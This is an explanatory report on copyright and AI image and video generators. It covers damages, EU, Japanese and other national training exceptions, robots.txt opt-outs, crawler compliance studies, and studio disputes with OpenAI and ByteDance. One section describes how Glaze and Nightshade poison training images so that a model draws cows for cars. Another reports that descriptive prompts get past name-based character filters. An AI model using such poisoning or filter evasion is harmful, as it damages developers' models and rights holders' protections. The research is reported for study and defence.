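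After *Cox*, an American court could not reach the Hangzhou result by the same reasoning, because "should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. A platform that hosts a fan's LoRA of the masked heroine would probably escape contributory liability unless it promoted the file. It could also rely on the takedown rules, which suit stored files better than newly generated pictures. The fan is at greater legal risk, because a file that does little except draw one protected character looks tailored to infringement, although the fan could answer that people also use it for parodies.

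### What a court could award

An owner who wins in the United States can claim its losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. The court sets statutory damages between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. They are generally available only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began.

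The number of works matters, and the number of outputs doesn't. Suppose that the studios prove wilful infringement of 150 films and programmes:

150 × $150,000 = $22.5 million

The maximum does not depend on how many pictures subscribers generated. At the $750 minimum, the total would be $112,500. Midjourney's reported revenue for 2024 was $300 million, so even the maximum would be 7.5% of one year's sales. The *Cox* jury's award reached $1 billion because that case covered 10,017 works (Bloomberg Law, *Case*, 2026), at almost $100,000 each.

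Counting works is harder with characters. The studios list Elsa under *Frozen*, *Frozen II* and two shorter films. The maximum statutory damages for one picture of her are $600,000 if it infringes all four films and $150,000 if it infringes only the first. Midjourney can cite a rule that all parts of a derivative work count as one work. The studios can reply that each film earns money on its own, which the Ninth Circuit treats as a sign of separate works.

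An injunction may be worth more to the studios than damages. They have asked the court to stop Midjourney from offering its image and video services without measures against copying. But for an illustrator with one registered drawing, even the maximum award might not cover the cost of a trial.

### Terms of service and indemnities

A contract between Midjourney and its subscriber doesn't bind Disney, so a clause forbidding infringement doesn't protect Midjourney if it is a direct infringer. The clause can help against a claim of inducement, because it suggests that the company didn't want infringing pictures, but it helps less if the company never enforces it. The studios call Midjourney's threat to cut off repeat infringers "lip service", given how many infringing pictures remain in its gallery.

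A contract can determine who ultimately pays. Under an indemnity, one party promises to cover the other's costs if a third party sues it. Midjourney warned subscribers in earlier versions of its terms that it would collect from anyone whose knowing infringement cost it money. Few subscribers could pay the damages a studio might win, so such a clause mostly serves as a deterrent.

Since 2023, Adobe, Microsoft and Google have offered to indemnify business customers of certain AI products against copyright claims. These indemnities usually exclude customers who infringe on purpose or switch off the filters. For example, a café chain might ask for "a friendly robot serving coffee" and print the result on its cups, but the robot is a near-copy of one in an illustrator's book. The illustrator can sue the chain, which is liable even though it had never seen the book. With an indemnity, the AI company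 would normally pay for the defence and the damages. If the chain had typed "Wall-E serving coffee", it would probably have to pay for both itself.

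## Exceptions and opt-outs outside the United States

American courts judge fair use after the copying, by weighing four factors. Most other countries have no defence that open, and their legislatures list in advance which uses need no permission and under what conditions. In the European Union, copying protected works to train a model is generally illegal unless a specific exception allows it (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

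The most important exceptions permit text and data mining, which means copying works to analyse them automatically. A developer that relies on one has to show that it met the exception's conditions, but not that its product is transformative or that illustrators still sell as much as before. This makes the outcome easier to predict where the conditions are clear, but several are unclear.

### The European Union's two exceptions

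The EU's rules on text and data mining are in Articles 3 and 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, which member states had to write into national law. The directive defines this mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive allows research organisations, libraries and museums to copy works for text and data mining in scientific research if they have lawful access to them. The copyright owner can't object, and a contract term that forbids the copying is unenforceable. Article 4 allows everybody else, including companies that sell image subscriptions, to copy works for mining if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't reserved the right to mine them. They may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires.

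Legislators agreed on this text before commercial image generators existed, and lawyers still disagree about whether training one counts as mining. Critics say that mining was meant to produce information about works, whereas a generator uses what it has learned to make competing ones. But the definition mentions patterns, which training extracts. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires model developers to respect reservations under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) notes that EU courts had so far consistently treated training as mining, although the Munich court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* refused to extend the exception to memorised lyrics.

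A developer without lawful access to a work can lose the exception even if nobody has reserved rights. In *GEMA v. Suno*, a case about a song generator, the Munich Regional Court found that Suno had circumvented download restrictions to take songs from YouTube and therefore had no lawful access, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). A developer that rips film trailers from YouTube to extract frames would face the same argument in Germany.

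### *Kneschke v. LAION*

For works on the open web, a reservation must be machine-readable. The directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples, but terms and conditions are usually in ordinary language meant for human readers. The main question in a German case about one photograph has become whether a reservation in ordinary language counts as machine-readable.

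The stock photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his pictures in LAION's collection in 2023 and asked for their removal. LAION replied that it held only links, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 to check it against its caption. According to the federal court's account of the facts, reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the file was a preview image from the website of a photo agency, whose terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

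The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's suit in September 2024. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* explains that the court nevertheless suggested a reservation in natural language could be machine-readable if technology existed that could detect it. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected that approach on 10 December 2025. It held that a machine must be able to interpret the reservation, and that Kneschke hadn't shown that machines could do so in the second half of 2021.

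The year of the download matters. A crawler in 2021 could find the word "bots" on a page but couldn't reliably tell what the page prohibited. Language models can now read such terms easily, so the same sentence might be a valid reservation against a download made in 2026. An artist would still be unwise to rely on it, because the Hamburg court put the burden of proof on the photographer. Blocking only some crawlers is also risky. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that a news publisher that had blocked certain named AI crawlers had not reserved its rights against a company whose crawler it hadn't named.

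The appeal court allowed LAION's download under both exceptions. Comparing a picture with its caption was already an analysis to obtain information, so the court didn't have to decide whether later training is mining. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* reports that the judges declined to exclude the preparation of training data from the exceptions, because the German legislature had stressed how much mining matters to machine learning. The judges also accepted LAION as a research organisation, although companies use its collection.

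This last holding worries photographers because no reservation can stop research copying under Article 3. But a company that trains a commercial generator from LAION's links makes its own copies and needs Article 4 to permit them. If the agency's website carried a valid reservation when the company made those copies, it would bind the company even if it didn't bind LAION.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. Kneschke's argument looks weak, since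 LAION repeated the comparison billions of times and any large analysis consists of small steps.

Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) described the federal court as poised to send questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of the directive is final. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

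### *Like Company v. Google*

The Court of Justice already has one case about generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, says that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and repeated them in the chatbot's answers. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records that a Budapest court referred questions in April 2025 and the Court of Justice held a hearing in March 2026. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, published his non-binding opinion on 3 November, and the judges have begun to deliberate.

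In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. Like Company was also relying on a special right of press publishers, which covers only the "online use" of their publications, and in his view training isn't an online use. For completeness, he added that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he would not extend this to obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites.

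Developers will cite this opinion, but it carries less weight on training than on the rest of the case. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The judges could decide the case without mentioning training. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) had considered the reference problematic and so urged the judges to be cautious. If the judges say nothing about training and the German court refers Kneschke's case, which concerns a photograph, that case may settle much of the law on mining.

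Szpunar's main advice concerns chatbots that fetch an article while answering a question. The publisher's right may be infringed if the chatbot got past a paywall, or if its answer repeats the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model or if it has taken no credible measures to prevent it. An image generator that searches the web for a comic before drawing raises a similar problem, though the illustrator would rely on ordinary copyright.

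### What the AI Act adds

Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU have needed a summary of their training content and a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must use state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect reservations under Article 4. Companies whose models were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its guidelines count large text-to-image and text-to-video models as general-purpose. Training a LoRA on twenty comic panels falls far below the guidelines' threshold.

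A voluntary code of practice describes what a copyright policy should contain. Companies that sign it promise to obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should not visit. They also promise not to bypass paywalls and to keep their crawlers off known piracy sites.

For artists, the summaries are the weakest part. In its template, the Commission asks large companies to name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content. A webcomic on its own small domain would rarely appear on that list, even if the company filled in the form more carefully than Midjourney did.

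The copyright policy is potentially more useful because much training takes place outside Europe, where EU copyright law doesn't directly govern the copying. According to the preamble to the AI Act, the duty to have such a policy applies wherever a company trains its model. But a preamble can't create a duty on its own, and a company could argue that European law doesn't let anyone reserve rights against copying in California.

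### Japan and the purpose of enjoyment

Japan's exception, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, has been in force since 2019. It lets anyone use a work, to the extent necessary, for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or letting others enjoy them. Reading a comic counts as enjoyment, but running it through a program that measures line widths does not. The article lists data analysis as an example of a permitted purpose. Copyright owners can't opt out, but the exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm their interests.

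According to official guidance from 2024, training a general generative model usually has no purpose of enjoyment, but the exception does not apply if enjoyment is one of the developer's purposes. It is one when someone fine-tunes a model to reproduce the creative expression in the training pictures, as a fan does with a LoRA meant to draw one heroine.

The guidance treats style as an idea, so a developer may train on a single illustrator's drawings to imitate their style. However, a small group of drawings by one artist can also share creative expression, such as the same creative treatment of a recurring figure. A developer that trains a model to reproduce that shared expression needs permission. Frequent near-copies in the output are evidence of this purpose, but a few may not be. The artist must therefore prove what the developer intended, with little more than the generated pictures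 as evidence.

The guidance's main view is that generated pictures that share only an artist's style do not unreasonably harm the artist's interests by competing with the artist's work, even in large numbers, although some of the experts involved thought they could. Judge Chhabria took nearly the opposite view of market dilution in *Kadrey*. The guidance finds unreasonable harm more readily when a developer copies a database that its owner sells for data analysis. It may also find harm when a developer gets around a technical block on a site whose owner seems likely to sell such a database later. A publisher that sells its archive as training data is therefore better protected than an artist who only objects.

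Japanese studios have still pressed for a rule requiring prior permission. After OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025, the trade body CODA, whose members include Studio Ghibli, asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works without permission. CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand and that a chance to object later doesn't remove liability. This is a good argument about clips that reproduce a character, but it is weaker for general training, where Article 30-4 often makes permission unnecessary.

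### Proposals in the United Kingdom, Australia and India

Britain's text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a second exception for commercial training, which would let rights holders opt out and require developers to be transparent. Of those who answered its online questionnaire, 88% wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's plan. Creators had campaigned for responses, so these figures don't measure public opinion, but they made the plan hard to defend. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option. No bill is known to have followed. A company that trains commercially in Britain still needs licences, while one that trains abroad may be beyond the reach of British law, as Getty found.

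Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised artists control over the use of their work for AI, including the price, and called anything less "theft". The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) reminded him of this in a letter on 2 November. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reports that the government was considering ways to let developers train on Australian works, and that these proposals leaked in September.

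The Coalition lists three options:

- statutory licensing, under which the law grants the licence and the developer pays for it
- extended collective licensing, under which a collecting society can also license works by people who aren't its members
- licensing quotas

In another letter from rights holders, the News/Media Alliance (2026) describes reports of a safe harbour for developers that pay into a fund or sign a set number of deals. EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026) reports that owners could block training through digital protections, which is why opponents call the plans an opt-out.

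The government had published no legislative text by early November, so the options critics were attacking could still change. All 23 members of a British alliance of creators' organisations had already signed a letter against an opt-out, according to the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). The Point's *‘Disbelief and anger’* (2026) reports that more than 400 people in Australian cartooning and comics signed an open letter within four days in early December.

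The Australian recording industry also published a poll of 1,524 adults. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*, reports that 78% wanted to keep requiring permission and 9% wanted to change the law. The margin is large even for a poll released by an interested party. But respondents apparently chose between permission and no permission, so the poll is weak evidence of how they would judge a scheme that pays artists.

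In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers would be allowed to train on any work they could lawfully access, and copyright owners couldn't refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute the money. The proposal isn't known to have become a bill.

### One webcomic in three legal systems

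Suppose an artist has published a webcomic on their own website since 2020 and owns the copyright. Crawlers copied the early pages in 2021. In December 2026 the artist decides that no developer should train on the comic.

| | What the artist must do | By when | Copies already used |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Add a machine-readable reservation wherever the comic appears | Before a crawler copies the page | Lawful for mining if the developer had lawful access and there was no valid reservation |
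| Japan | Gather evidence that a developer aimed to reproduce the comic's expression, or harmed a market such as the sale of datasets | No deadline for a reservation, because there isn't one | Lawful if the purpose was only analysis and the harm wasn't unreasonable |
| US | Register the copyright, and sue if necessary | For statutory damages, before the copying begins or within three months of publication | Depends on fair use |

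In the EU, an artist who reserves their rights now can fully protect pages they publish later, but only partly protect pages they posted in 2021. A developer that lawfully copied the old pages before the reservation may keep its files for as long as the mining requires. If it uses those files to train a new model in 2027, it makes new copies, and Article 4 doesn't state whether the later reservation applies to them. It probably should, because each new copy needs its own legal basis. The developer would object that it can't recheck billions of web addresses before every training run.

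A robots.txt file on the artist's website has no effect on a forum where fans have reposted the strips. No reservation will keep the comic out of a research collection made under Article 3.

A notice on the website has much less effect in Japan, although a technical block can help if the artist also plans to sell the comic as data. If a developer trained on the comic unlawfully, the guidance suggests that the artist can demand that the developer remove it from the training data. The artist usually can't demand that the developer destroy the model, unless it produces pictures similar to the comic so often that the model itself counts as a copy.

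In the United States, the artist's notice doesn't decide whether training is fair use, and registration matters more. A page published on 1 March 2027 qualifies for statutory damages if the artist registers it by 1 June, even if a crawler copied it the day it was published. Registering the 2021 pages now is too late for statutory damages over copying that began in 2021. The artist could still claim actual losses, but generally has three years to sue. In the Ninth Circuit, that period can start when the artist discovered, or should have discovered, the copying.

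### The case for opt-out and the case for opt-in

An opt-out system allows training on a picture unless the copyright holder objects, while an opt-in system requires their permission first. Most people who have pictures on the web will never do anything about training, so the default determines whether most pictures can be used.

The best argument for opt-out is the time it would take to ask every owner for permission. If finding an owner and getting an answer took one minute per picture, two billion pictures would take about 33 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 18,500 people. Many owners would never reply. Bulk licences avoid much of this work, as ImageAI's licence for 550 million Shutterstock pictures shows, but they cover only pictures that somebody has already catalogued for sale.

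*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief partly funded by Meta, adds that countries with strict rules will lack models that understand their own language and culture. Biga, an economist, acknowledges that easier access to data means less direct benefit for its owners, but defends freer training on the grounds that copyright still applies to what a model generates. This is a fair answer to Disney, whose characters anyone can recognise in an output, but it doesn't help an illustrator who loses card sales to AI-generated pictures of foxes that copy none of the illustrator's drawings. Copyright could give that illustrator leverage only through a right to refuse training or charge for it.

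Supporters of opt-in start from the rule that people need permission to copy, and argue that the company that wants the pictures should do the work of getting it. They also say that opt-out fails in practice. The News/Media Alliance calls registries burdensome and robots.txt unworkable, and cites experience in the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *Machine readable or not?* argued before the first Hamburg judgment that the European system was bound to fail without generally accepted standards.

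The photographer Kneschke lost on the opt-out even though the agency had forbidden bots in plain words. An agreed standard for opt-outs would solve this problem for future pictures, but it would not cover reposts, artists who have never heard of the standard, or files that developers copied years ago.

Opt-in, however, may pay individual artists very little. If a developer spent $100 million on licences for two billion pictures, each picture would earn 5 cents and an illustrator with 300 drawings would receive $15. The illustrator would benefit mainly from being able to refuse permission. The owners of large archives would collect most of the money, and the richest developers could most easily afford the licences.

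That power is worth less when a rightsholder would lose a lot by refusing. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. Artists who depend on a large platform for their readers are in a similar position. Even under opt-in, the platform could put consent to training in its terms of service, and an artist who refused would lose those readers.

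The Indian proposal, like statutory licensing in Australia, removes the need to ask each artist for permission and could pay artists who have never heard of reserving their rights. It would also take away the right to refuse, so an artist who objects to generators on principle would receive a small payment but could not keep their comics out of them.

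## How creators and platforms block, restrict or license use

While legislatures debate opt-in and opt-out rules, artists and companies have acted on their own. Artists mark their work as off limits to crawlers, or alter their pictures so that a model learns the wrong thing from them. Companies that run AI generators refuse some requests, often after a complaint, and some have paid for the pictures they use.

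### Asking crawlers to stay away

Most opt-outs are lines in a website's robots.txt file, where the owner usually has to name each crawler. GPTBot collects pages for OpenAI, ClaudeBot for Anthropic, and CCBot for Common Crawl, the web archive where LAION found its image links. An artist who blocks GPTBot but not CCBot may still have their work included in an image dataset.

Few sites opt out. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, found an opt-out on 45,837 of 3.4 million working sites in five European countries, or 1.3%. The rate was 0.70% for German addresses and 3.82% for Czech ones, although the same EU directive applies to both. Most of the difference comes from some hosting firms and shop platforms that write the opt-out into their customers' files by default, which accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. The opt-out appears on 60% to 95% of a company's sites when it is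 the default, but at most 2.1% of customers turn it on when they have to do so themselves.

A missing opt-out is therefore poor evidence that an artist agrees to training. An opt-out is also poor evidence that the site's owner ever thought about it, because a shop platform may have set it for a customer who never noticed. This could matter in court, since European law depends on whether the rights holder has reserved the right, and a developer might challenge a reservation that the platform made.

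Most artists want to keep AI crawlers off their websites but can't or don't. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists. More than 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers recruited through professional networks and social circles, so the sample may overrepresent opponents of AI. They also examined 1,182 artists' websites, most of them on one of eight hosting services. Of these services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a single switch to disallow AI crawlers, and 17% of its artists had turned it on. Carbonmade blocked two crawlers by default on all its artists' sites.

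*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, recommends that platforms provide clear opt-outs by default. It expresses doubt that companies will put users ahead of profit, citing decisions by Reddit and Tumblr to sell user data to AI developers.

### Which crawlers obey

A crawler can ignore robots.txt. Liu and colleagues set up two test websites that banned AI crawlers and monitored the sites for six months. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues banned most crawlers from a busy university website for two weeks. They measured the share of each crawler's requests that went to robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to request, so 100% means full compliance.

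| Crawler | Company | Liu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Obeyed | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Obeyed | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Obeyed | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Obeyed | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Did not obey | 3% |

The two results for Applebot may differ because other programs sometimes use a well-known crawler's name. Liu and colleagues checked internet addresses as well as names where they could, which would exclude many of these programs. The tests also covered assistants that fetch a page when a user asks for it, and 20 of 23 such programs from outside developers never checked robots.txt. An artist's robots.txt ban may therefore keep a comic out of OpenAI's training crawl but not stop a user's assistant from fetching a page to work from.

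Even when crawlers obey robots.txt, artists may have to choose between blocking them and being found in search. An illustrator who blocks Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine, may disappear from its results. To refuse only AI training, the illustrator has to add a robots.txt rule for a separate name, Google-Extended. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots with several uses, and notes that robots.txt has no way to state a price or a licence. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has introduced a robots.txt line that states separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training (*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026). This makes a site's preferences clearer, but crawlers can still ignore them. For stronger protection, Cloudflare also sells a service that refuses to deliver pages to AI crawlers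 it recognises.

Many pictures are added to a collection without anyone checking the artist's wishes. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion picture links and captions drawn from the same web archive as LAION's. They estimate that 122 million English entries carry a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the file's metadata. Among pictures from the 50 largest sources, 60% came from sites whose terms forbid scraping.

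About 11% of a random sample of pictures had watermarks. Developers would struggle to exclude these, because the best-balanced of four detection tools found only 59% of the watermarks, and about half the pictures it flagged had none. The people who collected the pictures also kept the address of each picture file but not of the page where it appeared, so a notice on an artist's page is lost if the site stores its pictures on another company's servers.

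A registry collects objections in one place, so the artist doesn't have to edit a website. The company Spawning opened one in 2022, and Stability AI promised to respect it when training Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 Spawning counted about 80 million opted-out pictures, most of them through agreements with platforms, including ArtStation and Shutterstock. Spawning later added a file called ai.txt, which a developer's software is meant to read when it downloads a picture. An artist who changes their mind can then reach developers still working from an old list, if those developers check the file. OpenAI announced a tool called Media Manager in May 2024 but did not have it ready by 2025 as planned.

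### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists alter their pictures themselves so that they don't have to rely on developers' cooperation. Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from the University of Chicago, make changes that people hardly notice but that mislead a model in training. Glaze protects an individual artist's style from anyone who fine-tunes a model on that artist's work. Nightshade is meant to damage general models trained on pictures without permission.

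Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, call the change a style cloak. The program picks a style far from the artist's own, such as a Van Gogh oil painting, and makes a version of the picture in that style. It then looks for a small change δ to the original picture x that solves this problem:

minimise distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(x in the other style)), with the visible size of δ below p

Φ is the part of a generator that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and p is the limit on visible change. If x is the rooftop panel, readers still see ink lines in the altered version, while the model receives numbers close to those of a thick oil painting. The ink and oil versions show the same subject, so the program uses nearly all of the permitted change to alter the style. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on twenty such panels should get a heroine in the wrong style.

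In the original tests, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures by four living artists and 195 historical ones, then asked artists to judge the imitations. For the living artists, 94% of raters called the protection successful, compared with 5% for uncloaked pictures. The success rate was still 87% when an artist had cloaked only a quarter of their online work, and it stayed above 85% against the countermeasures the team tried. Cloaking took 7.3 minutes per picture on an ordinary processor, or about 36 hours for an illustrator with 300 drawings.

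*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) observes that even a huge collection contains fairly few pictures for any one word. In a set of 600 million, "dragon" appeared in the captions of about 294,000 pictures (0.049%) and "anime" in about 162,000. Ordinary pictures with the same caption also differ so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade's pictures all push the model the same way. A protected picture of a car looks like a car to people but resembles a cow in the model's numerical representation.

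Fifty poisoned pictures were very likely to make Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version, draw cows when asked for cars. The effect spread to related words, so poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged pictures of dragons. After 250 attacks on different prompts, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything. The researchers hoped this risk would make developers respect opt-outs.

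Artists adopted the tools quickly. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 71% of the artists who had taken any action against AI used Glaze. The two tools had been downloaded more than 8.8 million times by June 2025, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

Later research suggests that the protection may not last. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested popular protections against style imitation and concluded in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that they give artists "a false sense of security". In 2025, researchers at Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio presented LightShed, a method that can detect and remove the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade. According to the University of Cambridge, they published it to warn artists about the tools' weaknesses.

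Artists who cloak their work with tools such as Glaze are at a disadvantage because an imitator can save a posted file and wait for better methods of getting around the cloak. A new version of Glaze doesn't protect copies already in circulation. The tools may still deter a casual imitator, but they don't offer enough protection to justify posting a picture the artist would otherwise have kept offline.

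### Filters for artists' names and characters

A company that runs a generator can also refuse a request, reword it, or check the picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists mainly stops prompts that name them. A user can still describe an artist's style without naming the artist, or upload one of the artist's drawings. Blocking a character is harder because a generator may draw the character even when the user hasn't asked for it.

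*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image generators produce copyrighted characters from prompts that don't name them, using 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. The words most likely to produce a character were those that appeared most often with its name in LAION's captions. Five such words worked almost as well as a 60-word description. DALL·E 3, OpenAI's generator at the time, refused prompts that named a character but drew some of the same characters from descriptions.

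The researchers then tried two defences on an open model, Playground v2.5. In the first, which OpenAI already used, a language model rewrites the prompt to make it more generic. The second is a negative prompt, which lists things the generator should avoid, such as "Mario" and "red hat".

| Prompt | Recognisable characters out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The character's name | 30 |
| A 60-word description without the name | 24 |
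| The name, after rewriting | 14 |
| The name, after rewriting, with a negative prompt | 4 |

The pictures still showed the general kind of thing users had asked for, such as a cartoon mouse. The counts are approximate because another AI model did the recognising, with 82.5% accuracy, but that error is too small to explain a fall from 30 to 4. The combined defence was less effective on a video model, where the count fell from 28 to 11.

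A negative prompt works only if the company knows which character to exclude. It can keep a list of Disney's characters, but the masked heroine of a small webcomic won't be on it unless her publisher complains. The filters therefore give more protection to the owners of famous characters. All the models in this study are now old, and there is no known comparable test of the leading generators of late 2026. The companies' conduct since the study offers some evidence of what they can block.

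### Sora 2, from opt-out to shutdown

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2, with an app for sharing clips, on 30 September 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the day before that studios would have to opt out if they didn't want their characters in users' videos, and that OpenAI would not accept a single opt-out covering a studio's whole catalogue. The app did, however, require real people's consent before others could use their likeness.

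The app had more than a million downloads in under five days, and users filled it with well-known characters. According to TheWrap, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big Hollywood studios, objected, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more detailed control over characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people. Three days later the MPA said that OpenAI, not the studios, was responsible for preventing infringement.

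After the trade body CODA complained to OpenAI, a group of Japanese publishers including Kodansha, Shueisha and Kadokawa issued a joint statement on 31 October calling for AI companies to obtain permission for training as well as for outputs. Altman's earlier change of policy didn't meet that demand, because filtering Sora's videos doesn't remove anime from its training data.

In December Disney became the first major studio to license its characters to Sora. Campaign Asia's *OpenAI shuts down Sora, billion-dollar Disney deal comes to an end* describes a three-year licence for short fan videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. It did not cover actors' faces or voices. Disney was to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants,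 which are rights to buy shares, with no cash licence fee. Reports often called it a billion-dollar deal, but that figure refers to Disney's planned stake, so other rights holders can't use it as a price for characters.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora (AP, 2026), and OpenAI and Disney began to wind down their partnership. City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset* observes that the partnership seems to have ended before it properly began. Downloads from Apple's American app store had fallen by 32% in December and by another 45% in January, to about 37% of November's level. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* cites an internal memo saying that OpenAI needed the computing power for more urgent work. Copyright disputes don't appear to have caused the closure, though tighter limits on characters may have made the app less fun.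 The episode shows that a company can change its default for outputs within days of a public outcry, but not whether people would have kept using a generator with licensed characters.

### The studios and Seedance

In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, released the video generator Seedance 2.0. A generated video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread widely online, and that month the Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance a letter demanding that the company stop infringing its members' works. ByteDance promised better safeguards. The next version of Seedance was also much better at following existing material. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), which introduced Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, advertises the use of up to 30 pictures and 10 video clips as references for one video. A filter that checks only the text prompt won't catch a film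 still among those pictures.

The dispute led to an agreement instead of a lawsuit by the MPA. On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding that covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports new safeguards on the video platform. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* describes a test in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use Hollywood characters and to recreate Cruise and Pitt. This suggests the safeguards have some effect, which is good for the studios, but a test of famous names reveals little about protection for anyone else.

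钟 (2026) notes in *美国电影协会与字节跳动达成谅解备忘录*, a Chinese report, that the agreement between the MPA and ByteDance leaves the scope of licensing, the monitoring and the way to settle disputes unclear. The agreement also doesn't bind people outside the MPA. In October a court let a suit go ahead over YouTube videos that ByteDance allegedly scraped to train its MagicVideo models, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). A comics artist in the same position would have to sue or negotiate alone.

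### What licensed pictures cost

Several companies sell generators trained on licensed pictures. *Dream machine* (2026) lists Adobe's Firefly, which uses Adobe's stock library together with openly licensed and very old works, and Bria, whose suppliers include Getty Images and Alamy. For video, it lists Moonvalley's Marey. A licence from a library doesn't always mean each artist agreed to training. Adobe relied on contracts that many contributors had signed before Firefly existed. Its library also contained AI-generated pictures, some from Midjourney. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that AI-generated pictures made up about 5% of Firefly's training set, so unlicensed work can indirectly influence a "licensed" model.

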